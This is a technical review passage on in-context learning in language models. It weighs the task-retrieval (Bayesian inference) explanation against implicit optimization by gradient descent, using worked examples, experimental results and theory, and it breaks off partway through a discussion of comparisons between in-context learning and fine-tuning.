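# Task retrieval and implicit optimization as explanations of in-context learning

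## The two explanations and what each predicts

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. The prompt can be as short as "Greece: Athens, Japan: Tokyo, Peru: Lima, Turkey:", which a capable model continues with "Ankara". Each country-capital pair is a demonstration, and "Turkey" is the query. The prompt contains neither an instruction nor the word "Ankara". If we replace the capitals with currencies (euro, yen, sol), the same model continues with "lira". An explanation of in-context learning must therefore account for how the demonstrations change what the model computes for the query.

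In-context learning drew wide attention with GPT-3 in 2020, partly because nobody had trained GPT-3 to learn from examples. In pretraining, the long first phase of training, it was trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. One explanation, task retrieval, is that the model uses the demonstrations, the examples in its prompt, to identify a task it already learned in pretraining. The other, implicit optimization, is that the model fits a predictor to the demonstrations as it reads them, using steps like those of gradient descent. The predictions of strict forms of the two explanations differ most for tasks that pretraining never covered and for prompts with hundreds of demonstrations.

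### The parts of the model

These language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer computes an output from these vectors and adds it to them. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to compute a probability for each possible next token. The whole computation, from input to prediction, is called a forward pass.

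Attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head assigns a weight to each token so far, takes a weighted sum of information from those tokens, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. The 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model common in this research, has 1,024 heads across 32 layers.

Token induction heads, which are especially well understood, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. If a novel has already mentioned "the Dursleys", such a head helps the model complete the name the next time it begins. The head relies on another head in an earlier layer, which records at each position the identity of the preceding token. The induction head can then search for a position where the preceding token matches the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage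 and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as one that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that came next the first time and raises that token's probability. This literal copying cannot produce "Ankara", because the word does not appear in the prompt.

Researchers use ablation and activation patching to test what an attention head contributes. In an ablation, they replace the head's output with an uninformative value, often its average over many prompts, and measure how much worse the model does. In activation patching, they run the model on a corrupted prompt, insert an activation from an intact one, and check whether the model recovers the right answer. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, corrupt prompts by shuffling the answers among the demonstrations, so that Greece might be paired with Lima. They then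 replace one head's output at a time with its average over intact prompts, and score the head by how much the probability of the correct answer rises. An ablation can miss a head's importance if other heads do similar work. Patching shows that an activation can help restore the answer, but not that the model normally relies on it.

### The two views

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave task retrieval its standard form. They assume that a hidden concept governs each pretraining document. A short biography, for example, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far, and it can do the same with a prompt of name-nationality pairs. In Bayesian terms, the model starts with a prior probability for each task it learned in pretraining,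 uses the demonstrations to update the prior to a posterior, and predicts by averaging the tasks' answers, weighted by that posterior.

Athens, Tokyo and Lima are both the capitals and the largest cities of their countries, so the three demonstrations in the capital prompt fit either task equally well. For Turkey, the capital task gives Ankara and the largest-city task gives Istanbul. If the prior odds favor the capital task by nine to one, the posterior odds stay at nine to one, and the model gives Ankara a higher probability than Istanbul. A fourth demonstration, "Canada: Ottawa", would nearly eliminate the largest-city task, because Ottawa is not Canada's largest city.

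On the implicit-optimization view, the demonstrations act as a small training set. The layers adjust a predictor inside the forward pass to reduce its error on the demonstrations, and the answer is that predictor's output for the query. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, reduces error by moving the parameters in small steps in the direction that lowers it fastest. For the capital prompt, the predictor might be a linear map from country vectors to city vectors. Successive layers would correct the map until it sends Greece close to Athens, Japan close to Tokyo and Peru close to Lima.

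The scope of the claim varies between papers. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) frames it as a hypothesis about transformers trained on sequence-prediction tasks, bases it on models with a simplified, linear form of attention, and allows that gradient descent may be one method among many. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022) goes further, applying the idea to off-the-shelf GPT models on real language tasks. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi object that although some choice of weights lets a transformer simulate gradient descent, it doesn't follow that pretraining on ordinary text produces such weights.

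### Source, computation and form

Arguments about the two views often conflate three questions: where the task knowledge comes from, what computation combines the demonstrations, and what form the result takes inside the model. An experiment can answer one of these questions without answering the others.

In the capital prompt, the link between Turkey and Ankara has to come from the weights, since it can't be calculated from the examples of Greece, Japan and Peru. If a prompt instead assigns an invented code number to each country, the codes exist only in the prompt. Many tasks draw on both sources. For example, a model that sorts film reviews under two nonsense labels gets its notion of a favorable review from the weights and the meaning of the labels from the demonstrations.

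A model could also learn in context without weighing known tasks or performing gradient descent. Olsson and colleagues liken induction heads to a nearest-neighbor method, which searches the earlier examples for the most similar case and reuses its answer. Such a method improves with more examples, but it doesn't select a task from pretraining or minimize an error. Evidence that a model learns something new from its prompt therefore counts against strict retrieval, but it is not by itself evidence for gradient descent.

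The form of the result is also an open question. It could be a single vector that stands for the task. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, investigate whether transformers encode smaller models in their activations and update these models as examples appear. If so, the result would include the parameters of a fitted model. *Learning without training* (2025) treats the result as an implicit change to the network's own weights. Or there may be no stored result, if attention heads attend to the demonstrations only when the query arrives.

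A compact vector could be either the address of a stored task or the product of fitting, so finding one would not show where the task came from. Work on small transformers supports this caution. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a "task recognition head", a circuit that encodes pieces of the context, pools them into a summary and decodes a prediction. This circuit can generalize beyond the training tasks even though it resembles pure retrieval, but it needs much tighter conditions to do so than a statistical version of the induction head does.

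### What the strict versions predict

A strict retrieval model does exact Bayesian inference over a fixed set of pretraining tasks. A strict optimization model fits a general-purpose predictor by gradient descent and starts with no preference for tasks seen in pretraining. The two models make different predictions on most of the tests researchers have run.

| Test | Strict task retrieval | Strict implicit optimization |
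|---|---|---|
| A task absent from pretraining | Fails: the answer follows whichever known task, or mixture of known tasks, fits best | Succeeds if the predictor can express the task and has enough demonstrations |
| Accuracy from 1 to 1,000 demonstrations | Rises fast, then stays flat once one task dominates the posterior | Starts low and keeps rising until the predictor has fitted all it can express |
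| Wrong labels | Little harm while the inputs, format and range of answers still point to the right task; no new rule learned | Growing harm as wrong labels accumulate; a consistent wrong rule replaces the right one |
| Order of demonstrations | No effect | No effect if every step uses all the demonstrations; some effect if steps take them one at a time |

The retrieval entry for a novel task follows from Bayes' rule, since a task with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero after any number of demonstrations. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) makes the same point about training: the best predictor for a fixed set of training tasks treats every prompt as one of those tasks, or as a weighted mixture when several are plausible.

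How well retrieval handles a new task depends on how the task is new. A linear function with unfamiliar coefficients still belongs to a familiar class, so a prior over the whole class already covers it. Retrieval may also handle a new combination of known parts. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) accepts that a posterior cannot select a task with zero pretraining probability, but proposes that a model can complete a long task of this kind through subtasks that pretraining covered. A task outside every familiar class is harder for retrieval to explain.

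The early plateau in the second row occurs because the posterior sharpens quickly. If each demonstration is on average ten times as probable under the right task as under a rival, three demonstrations put the odds at a thousand to one, and later ones add almost nothing. Rivals that closely resemble the right task take longer to rule out. Fine-tuning by gradient descent needs more data. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 0.42 with 8 demonstrations to 0.69 with 512 on a news-classification set, and from 0.49 to 0.75 on a film-review set. They report that in-context learning reached comparable accuracy with far fewer demonstrations, and suggest that the model may recognize the task and draw on what it already knows. This is fair evidence against equating in-context learning with ordinary fine-tuning, but weaker evidence against implicit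 optimization in general, since a small predictor inside the activations need not overfit the way seven billion parameters do.

Wrong labels do less damage on the retrieval view because the labels are only part of the evidence about the task. Xie and colleagues show in their theory that the inputs also carry information about it. For example, a list of countries followed by capital cities suggests that the task is to name each country's capital, even when the pairs are scrambled.

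Sensitivity to order is the one test on which the strict versions of both explanations do badly. When observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, an exact Bayesian predictor gives the same predictions whatever the order. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) bases its tests on this property. Gradient descent on the average error over a batch is also unaffected by order, but the outputs of language models change with it. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight demonstrations in ten different orders and found that its output probabilities varied more than those of the same model after fine-tuning. In-context learning was also more sensitive to order than stochastic gradient descent and Adam, two variants of gradient descent that can depend on order.

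Sensitivity to the order of examples may come more from the architecture than from any learning rule. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) found in experiments that models in which each token can attend only to earlier tokens were more sensitive to order than models in which tokens can attend in both directions.

Defenders of the Bayesian explanation can also make a weaker claim, that models only approximate Bayesian prediction. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that order effects refute exact Bayesian prediction, and measure how much worse the model predicts as a result. They gave Qwen2.5-7B sequences of 256 random binary symbols and compared its lightly smoothed prediction of the next symbol with the exact Bayesian one. The model's predictions were worse by about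 0.02 bits. So a model can depart from exact Bayesian prediction and still predict almost as well as a Bayesian would, at least on sequences as simple as coin flips.

The predictions in the table start to overlap once both sides loosen their claims like this. The prior in the retrieval account can cover an infinite family of tasks, and gradient descent in the optimization account can start from a point learned in pretraining, so that a few demonstrations are enough to steer it. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) cites many results in which gradient descent approximates a Bayes-optimal predictor, and in linear regression with normally distributed coefficients and noise, the two approaches can produce the same function. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves a related equivalence for squared error, linear prediction and fixed features,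 where explicitly adapting parameters and implicitly routing on context both amount to kernel ridge regression, a standard way of predicting from similar examples. A curve that fits a loose version of either explanation therefore does little to show which one is right.

### Two measures of in-context learning

Researchers also use "in-context learning" for two different measurements. One is few-shot accuracy, which is how often the model answers the query correctly after a handful of demonstrations. The other is how much the loss falls over a long text. Loss is the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability, and it tends to drop as the context grows. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic measured this fall as the difference between the average loss at the 50th token and at the 500th. They preferred this measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, though they granted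 that it doesn't isolate specific behaviors.

Their study made induction heads the leading candidate for the mechanism of in-context learning. It covered 34 transformers. In those with more than one layer, the gap rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and induction heads appeared in the same window. A gain of 0.4 nats multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 1.5. One-layer models, which cannot build the two-head circuit, showed neither change. When the team altered the architecture so that a single layer could do induction, the gap rose in those models too. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the gap. The team had no such ablations for large models and called its evidence there correlational.

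Olsson and colleagues also looked for induction heads that do more than literal copying. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found some that also helped with translation and one that matched patterns. They gave the model lines such as "blue pear: 3", where the number indicated whether the first word was a color or a month and whether the second was a fruit or an animal. The pattern-matching head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. The team picked these examples by hand and offered them only as evidence that a broader role for induction heads is plausible.

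Most of that case concerns the fall in loss, and it applies less well to few-shot accuracy than one might expect. Yin and Steinhardt found that different heads matter most for the two measures. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model with no loss on tokens that an induction head could have predicted, which excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. Early in training, this model repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, against 93.7% for a normally trained model. A control that excluded the same number of tokens at random scored 93.5%, so the drop came from the choice of tokens.

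The altered model retained its few-shot ability. On 34 tasks that require an answer not copied from the prompt, such as naming a country's capital, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. When no demonstration shared the query's answer, the altered model scored 22.1% and the normal one 15.1%. Both models are small, their scores are low, and the main comparison uses only one training run of each, though a larger pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends.

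The loss measure gave a very different result for the same two models. On the usual gap in loss between tokens 50 and 500, the normal model showed its sudden jump, while the altered one seemed to get worse over training. When Şahin and colleagues recomputed the gap on tokens that copying could not predict, the jump disappeared and the difference between the two models was no longer statistically detectable.

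## Text generated from known tasks: in-context learning as Bayesian inference

Xie and colleagues turned their assumption that a hidden concept governs each pretraining document into a model simple enough to prove theorems about. To generate a document, they draw a concept at random from a family of concepts, then produce the tokens with a hidden Markov model, which moves at random among hidden states and emits a token at each one. The concept sets the probabilities of moving between states.

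A model that predicts such text perfectly has to compute

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over all concepts. (It becomes an integral if the concepts form a continuum.) This is the posterior predictive distribution. Its second factor is the posterior, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to the concept's prior times the probability of the prompt under that concept.

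Suppose a model knows two tasks, with priors of 0.1 and 0.9, and each demonstration is four times as likely under the first as under the second. The odds on the first task start at 1 to 9 and quadruple with each demonstration, so after n demonstrations they are 4^n/9. The probability of the first task rises from 0.10 to 0.31, 0.64, 0.88 and 0.97 over four demonstrations. If the first task answers the query with "Ankara" and the second with "Istanbul", the model gives "Ankara" these same probabilities, and "Ankara" becomes the top answer after the second demonstration.

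The factor of four compares only the two known tasks. The first task's posterior probability would reach 0.97 just as quickly even if a third task, absent from pretraining, fitted the demonstrations a thousand times better than either. A Bayesian predictor can therefore assign high probability to a task that fits the demonstrations badly.

### When the right concept wins

Prompts don't look much like pretraining text. A biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", but a list of name-nationality pairs makes this kind of jump at every line break. Such jumps are improbable under every concept, and may be especially improbable under the right one. Suppose each jump in the two-task example is five times as likely under the second task as under the first. Each demonstration then multiplies the odds on the first task by 4/5 instead of 4, and the probability of the first task falls to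 0.04 after four demonstrations.

Xie and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition that they call distinguishability. For each wrong concept, they compare its prediction for every token of a demonstration with the prediction under the right concept, and measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The sum over the demonstration's k tokens is the average log-likelihood advantage that one demonstration gives the right concept. The condition is

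KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_k > ε_start + ε_delim

where the two error terms bound the damage from starting each demonstration afresh and from the delimiter, the symbol between demonstrations. In the two-task example, the advantage is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, and the jump costs ln 5, or about 1.61.

If the condition holds for every wrong concept, the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible one as the number of demonstrations goes to infinity. Longer demonstrations make the condition easier to meet, since they add terms on the left and none on the right, but it is still demanding. The start term is the logarithm of one over a lower bound on the probability of every starting state, so with 100 hidden states it is at least ln 100, or 4.6 nats. To outweigh that term alone, each demonstration has to be about a hundred times more likely under the right concept than under the wrong one. The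 condition is sufficient but not necessary, so in-context learning may work well without it. For concepts too similar to satisfy it, Xie and colleagues prove under further assumptions that the extra error shrinks roughly as 1/k, because concepts that are hard to tell apart also tend to give the same answers.

The theorem does not cover novel tasks, because it assumes that the right concept belongs to the family behind the pretraining text. It also assumes that the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly, so it does not explain how a transformer might compute a posterior or whether training would produce a transformer that does. The guarantee holds only as the number of demonstrations goes to infinity, so it does not predict accuracy with, say, eight demonstrations.

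### The GINC experiments

To test the theory on trained networks, Xie and colleagues built GINC, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents and about ten million tokens, generated from five concepts. Each hidden state pairs one of ten entities with one of ten properties, and a lookup table turns the pair into a token. The entity usually stays the same from one token to the next, as in a passage about Einstein, and the concept determines how the property changes.

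They trained transformers of three sizes on this text, along with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and has no attention heads. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the demonstrations, as the theory predicts. With 64 demonstrations of ten tokens each, the averages over five training runs were:

| Vocabulary size | 4-layer transformer | 12-layer transformer | 16-layer transformer | LSTM |
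|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.2% | 81.2% | 84.7% | 95.8% |
| 100 | 67.4% | 84.6% | 88.7% | 95.8% |
| 150 | 92.8% | 98.4% | 98.1% | 99.2% |

The LSTM had the highest accuracy at every vocabulary size, so this kind of in-context learning doesn't require attention. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs may do well here because they resemble hidden Markov models. They also point out that at vocabulary size 50 the two larger transformers had the same validation loss, 1.33, but different in-context accuracy. The theory doesn't explain such a gap, but the uncertainty intervals (±7.1 and ±3.4 points) overlap, so it may not be real.

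Two changes to the training data removed the effect. After pretraining on a single concept, a four-layer transformer did not improve with more demonstrations. In-context learning also failed after pretraining on random transitions, even though that text contained every possible pair of neighboring tokens. The network seems to need pretraining that requires it to infer which of several concepts generated the text.

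The most important test for choosing between the two explanations used concepts absent from training. When Xie and colleagues gave the four-layer transformer prompts from five new random concepts, in-context learning failed, as strict retrieval predicts. A concept in GINC is a table of transition probabilities between properties, so these were only new members of a familiar class, and a general-purpose learner should have been able to learn them. But the network was trained on only five members of that class, and a prior learned from thousands might have covered the new ones too. Xie and colleagues also suggest that a model that learned content and syntax separately could handle a new pairing of the two.

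They also tested whether longer demonstrations help GPT-3, as they should if the inputs carry evidence about the concept. On a passage-completion task, GPT-3 scored 69.8% with five short examples and 70.7% with five long ones. Repeating the five short examples gave no gain (69.6%), while ten different short examples gave 71.4%. The pattern fits the theory, but differences of about one point are weak evidence.

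### Do language models predict as a Bayesian would?

The GINC networks were trained only on text constructed to meet the theory's main assumptions. Ordinary text may not meet them, so *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested pretrained language models directly and concluded that their in-context learning is not Bayesian. The test uses the martingale property, which requires that a predictor's forecast not change, on average, when it is given data it generated itself.

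Coin flips illustrate the property. After 30 heads in 50 flips, a Bayesian who started with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 31/52, or about 0.596. Suppose the Bayesian samples the next flip from this forecast and updates on the result. A head raises the forecast to 0.604, and a tail lowers it to 0.585. Weighted by their probabilities, the two new forecasts average to exactly 31/52. The same holds for any prior, provided that the Bayesian treats the flips as exchangeable. A predictor that violates the property therefore can't be a Bayesian of this kind, whatever its prior.

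Falck and colleagues ran the test on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4. With 50 observed coin flips and 25 generated by the model, most models stayed within the range expected under Bayesian inference; GPT-4 was the main exception. With 100 generated flips, more models fell outside that range. On draws from a normal distribution, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian reference under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed a text version about patients, in which a symptom raised the chance of a disease from 0.3 to 0.7.

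The drift over long runs is probably the weakest evidence against the Bayesian account. A model with a 1% chance of going off track at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues make a similar argument for keeping most of their runs short. The failures on shorter runs are stronger evidence, although the models are now old and the data were simple and synthetic.

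The martingale test assumes exchangeable data, but the ideal predictor in the theory of Xie and colleagues does not treat demonstrations as exchangeable. In a hidden Markov model, the state at the end of one demonstration can affect the start of the next, so order carries some information. When they rearranged the same four demonstrations in GINC, accuracy varied by 10–40%, though nobody has established how much of that variation would also occur with an exact Bayesian predictor. A failed martingale test is therefore stronger evidence against Bayesian inference over unordered examples than against Bayesian inference over documents, where order usually matters.

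Later coin-flip experiments clarify how the models go wrong. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that every open model they tested began with a bias toward heads. Models without instruction tuning gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. Seeing actual flips changed their estimates much more. Three flips helped significantly, although even 100 did not close the gap entirely. When the coin's bias switched from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through a sequence, Bayesian updating described the models best if older flips gradually lost weight. With a discount factor of 0.9 per flip, for example, a flip ten steps back counts about a third as much as the latest. This kind of rule depends on the order of the flips, so it is not exchangeable, but it is a sensible way to track a coin whose bias might change.

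It isn't clear that larger models are more Bayesian. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that across five model families, larger and more capable pretrained models updated more coherently. Gupta and colleagues found no such benefit on coin flips in Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In *BayesBench* (2026), larger models distinguished coins of different bias more clearly but often became far too confident, while smaller ones stayed too close to even odds. Scale may help models update in the right direction more than it helps them update by the right amount.

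### The cost of order

In reply to the martingale result, Chlon and colleagues calculate how much of a model's loss relative to a Bayesian comes from the order of the examples. Suppose the Bayesian forecast for heads is 0.6, and two orderings of the same flips lead a model to forecast 0.5 and 0.7. The average forecast matches the Bayesian one, but a model that sees only one ordering loses about 0.03 bits per prediction. They prove that, in general, the expected loss from a single ordering, relative to the Bayesian, equals the loss of the averaged forecast plus a penalty for not averaging. In this sense, a model could be Bayesian on average over orderings while departing from Bayes on each one.

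In their experiments, much of the order effect came from the way transformers encode position. Restarting the position numbers at each demonstration in Qwen2.5-7B cut the variation between orderings by a factor of about 21 on a Bayesian prediction task, and raised the loss by 0.02 nats. On a task where the first demonstration had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. Small transformers trained without position information, and with a readout that ignored order, showed no order sensitivity beyond rounding error.

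Order made little practical difference on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Averaging Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts over 16 orderings changed accuracy from 69.9% to 70.1%, which is within noise. Of the 359 questions that the averaged forecasts got wrong, 319 were wrong under every ordering. MMLU has no known Bayesian answer to compare with, so this result doesn't show whether the model is Bayesian.

The argument assumes that order is irrelevant to the task, and the comparison with Bayes also needs a known reference and a fixed set of possible answers. Even close agreement with the reference does not show how the model computes its forecasts, and Chlon and colleagues explicitly do not claim that transformers contain literal posteriors. They compared Qwen2.5-7B's averaged forecasts with the Bayesian reference and with a rule that forecasts the observed frequency of each symbol. After four binary symbols,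 the model's forecasts were 0.13 bits closer to the Bayesian reference than to the rule. By 256 symbols, the distances to the two were indistinguishable.

Add-one smoothing, which adds one to each count before computing frequencies, was much harder to distinguish from the Bayesian reference. It gives exactly the same predictions as Bayesian inference with a uniform prior. On tasks this simple, inferring a posterior and fitting a parameter to the data can be the same calculation, so agreement with the Bayesian reference does not favor task retrieval over implicit optimization here.

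In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested models' stated probabilities in games of twenty questions and in an invented world of proteins and experiments, where the exact posterior is known or can be closely approximated. Models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. Modern reasoning models computed the exact posterior in the simpler cases, and with code they came close even when the posterior had no closed form. A model that works through Bayes' rule step by step, or runs a program, does something different from inferring a task within one forward pass, so the failures without reasoning are more relevant to in-context learning than the successes with it.

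### Bayes gap and posterior variance

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, return to theory and allow for tasks of several types. To generate a prompt, they pick one of finitely many types, such as linear functions or a particular family of curves, then draw one function of that type and produce noisy examples of it. The predictor with the lowest average squared error is the posterior mean, the average of all candidate functions weighted by their posterior probability. The expected error of any other predictor then splits into two parts:

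error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the squared distance between the model's prediction and the posterior mean. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains even with exact Bayesian inference. If the posterior mean is 2.0 with a variance of 0.25, a model that predicts 2.3 has an expected squared error of 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34. Better pretraining can reduce only the 0.09, and reducing the 0.25 requires more demonstrations.

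Despite the paper's title, this identity is no evidence that transformers are Bayesian. It holds for any bounded predictor, including one that ignores its prompt. The substantive claim is that pretraining shrinks the Bayes gap. For N pretraining prompts with p examples each, and a network with m learned features, Wakayama and Suzuki bound the gap, up to constants and logarithms, by

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

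where d is the dimension of an example and α measures how smoothly the Bayesian prediction varies. The first term is the error from having too few features, and the other two come from limited pretraining data. The proof applies only to a simplified transformer that gives every demonstration equal attention. Such a network cannot be sensitive to order, so the proof assumes away one of the main departures from Bayes in real models. In experiments with a standard GPT-2 architecture, the gap did shrink as N and p grew.

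The result on posterior variance does not depend on the architecture. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that uncertainty about the type of task falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations, provided that each one favors the true type on average. The remaining variance is at most the minimax risk for that type, which is the worst-case error of the best possible method. In an experiment with one linear and one nonlinear family, about three demonstrations were often enough to bring the transformer close to a Bayesian predictor given the family in advance. Wakayama and Suzuki present this as consistent with the Bayesian curves that other researchers have fitted to longer prompts.

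The theory assumes that the test task comes from the same mixture of types as the pretraining tasks. It allows for a shift in the inputs and for new functions of a familiar type, but not for a new type of task. When the function is new, the first few demonstrations identify its type, much as in task retrieval, and later ones determine the particular function, which looks more like fitting. The theorem does not specify how a transformer does the fitting, but gradient descent is one candidate for linear functions.

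## Linear regression in a forward pass: in-context learning as gradient descent

Linear functions became the standard test case for implicit optimization in 2022, when researchers trained small transformers on prompts made of numbers. Each prompt lists some inputs and outputs of one linear function and ends with an input whose output is missing. The function changes from prompt to prompt, so the network can't store the answer in its weights and has to work it out from the demonstrations. The functions used for testing are also new to the network, but they are linear like the ones it was trained on.

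In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained standard transformers this way. According to the summary in *Learning without training*, the transformers predicted about as well as least squares, the usual method of fitting a linear function. But this accuracy doesn't show how they make their predictions. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer with suitable weights can carry out gradient descent or ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients and also gives a Bayesian answer under some priors. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues then gave a simpler construction in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, with one attention layer for each gradient step.

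Such a construction shows only that a transformer can perform gradient descent, not that one trained on regression prompts does so, let alone one pretrained on ordinary text. Shen and colleagues complain that the literature uses "transformer" and "in-context learning" for both kinds of trained model, which makes evidence about one look like evidence about the other.

### One attention layer, one gradient step

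Take the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3. The function is y = 2x, so the right answer is 6. A predictor with a single weight w answers wx, and its loss on the demonstrations is

L(w) = ½[(w·1 − 2)² + (w·2 − 4)²]

The gradient is the sum of each error times its input, (w·1 − 2)·1 + (w·2 − 4)·2. At a starting weight of 0, this equals −2 − 8 = −10. Gradient descent moves the weight against the gradient, so with a step size of 0.1, the weight becomes 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. The prediction for the query is now 3.0, halfway to the right answer.

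An attention layer can reach the same 3.0 without ever computing the new weight. Written out in full, the prediction after one step is

w₁x = w₀x + η Σ (yᵢ − w₀xᵢ)(xᵢ·x)

where w₀ is the starting weight, η is the step size and the sum runs over the demonstrations. Each term is an error multiplied by the product of a demonstration's input and the query. Attention computes sums of this form. A head turns each demonstration into two vectors, a key and a value, and turns the query into a third. It multiplies each value by the inner product of its key with the query's vector, then adds up the results. Standard attention also passes the inner products through a softmax, which converts them into positive weights that add up to one. Linear attention leaves this out.

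So let the key be xᵢ and the value be the error yᵢ − w₀xᵢ. With a starting weight of 0, the errors are just the outputs 2 and 4, and the attention sum is

0.1 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 0.1 × 30 = 3.0

The two calculations differ only in the order of multiplication. Gradient descent multiplies each error by its input, sums the products, and then multiplies the sum by the query, while attention multiplies each input by the query first.

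Each additional layer performs another step of gradient descent. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, a layer updates the demonstrations as well as the query. It subtracts from each demonstration's output the part that the new weight already predicts, so outputs of 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. The next layer then fits these remainders in the same way.

| | Remainder at x = 1 | Remainder at x = 2 | Equivalent weight | Prediction for x = 3 |
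|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| After layer 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| After layer 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

The weight approaches 2 and the prediction approaches 6, although no token ever holds the weight itself.

The step size of 0.1 suits this prompt but not longer ones. With two copies of each demonstration, one step takes the weight exactly to 2. With four copies, the weight overshoots to 4, and the next step takes it back to 0. Von Oswald and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the step by the number of demonstrations. Shen and colleagues object that this number then has to be stored in a fixed weight matrix, even though it varies from prompt to prompt, and that nobody has explained how training would put it there. Softmax attention averages automatically because its weights sum to one, but it also distorts the inner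 products, so the result is no longer exactly a gradient step.

### What training on regression prompts produces

Networks trained on regression seem to learn a slightly better method than standard gradient descent. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) summarizes a result by Ahn and colleagues that a simplified linear transformer, at its optimum, performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which a learned matrix multiplies the gradient before the step. The matrix reflects the statistics of the training inputs, so the step can be longer in directions where inputs vary little.

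With a single input, the matrix is a number. In the numerical example, suppose inputs are 1 or 2 equally often, so their average square is 2.5. If the loss is an average over demonstrations, a step size of 1/2.5 = 0.4 takes the weight from 0 to very nearly 2 on a long prompt. The same step gives 0.8 on a prompt that happens to contain only the input 1 and 3.2 on one that contains only the input 2, while least squares would give exactly 2 in both cases. A one-step learner therefore keeps improving as the list of demonstrations grows, even without noise, and makes recognizable mistakes on prompts with an unbalanced mix of inputs.

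Ott analyzes a two-layer linear transformer with two-dimensional inputs and the same weights in both layers. The best weights only rescale the gradient for context lengths below 15, but also rotate it at 15 and above. So the optimum isn't a plain gradient step, even in one of the simplest possible cases.

The evidence on larger networks is less settled. According to Shen and colleagues, Akyürek and colleagues found behavior like gradient descent only in small models, while larger models' predictions were closer to those of least squares. Von Oswald and colleagues claimed that larger transformers still perform gradient descent, but after transforming the data. The disagreement is hard to resolve from predictions alone, because gradient descent with enough well-chosen steps also reaches the least-squares answer.

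The starting point also matters when there are only a few steps. In the first example, one step from a weight of 0 reaches 1.0, while one step from 1 reaches 1.5. A network that runs gradient descent therefore needs a sensible initial guess as well as the right update. *The initialization determines whether in-context learning is gradient descent* (2025), a NeurIPS workshop paper, makes the claim stated in its title.

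### The case for gradient descent in language models

For models pretrained on ordinary text, the main evidence for this view comes from *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, by Dai, Sun and colleagues, which uses the same identity in the opposite direction. Gradient descent changes a linear layer's weights by a sum of error signals times inputs, so the trained layer's output equals its original output plus an attention sum whose values are those error signals. Conversely, a linear attention head's output on a prompt equals its output without the demonstrations plus a sum over the demonstration tokens, and this sum has the form of a weight update.

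The identity assumes linear attention, so for real models it is an approximation. A bigger gap is that error signals in training come from a loss, while the attention values in a pretrained model are whatever its weights produce and need not be errors.

To test whether the analogy holds in practice, Dai and colleagues compared in-context learning with actual fine-tuning on six classification datasets, using two GPT-style models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. To keep the fine-tuning close to in-context learning, they trained once on the same examples (32 at most) in the same order, and updated only the matrices that produce keys and values.

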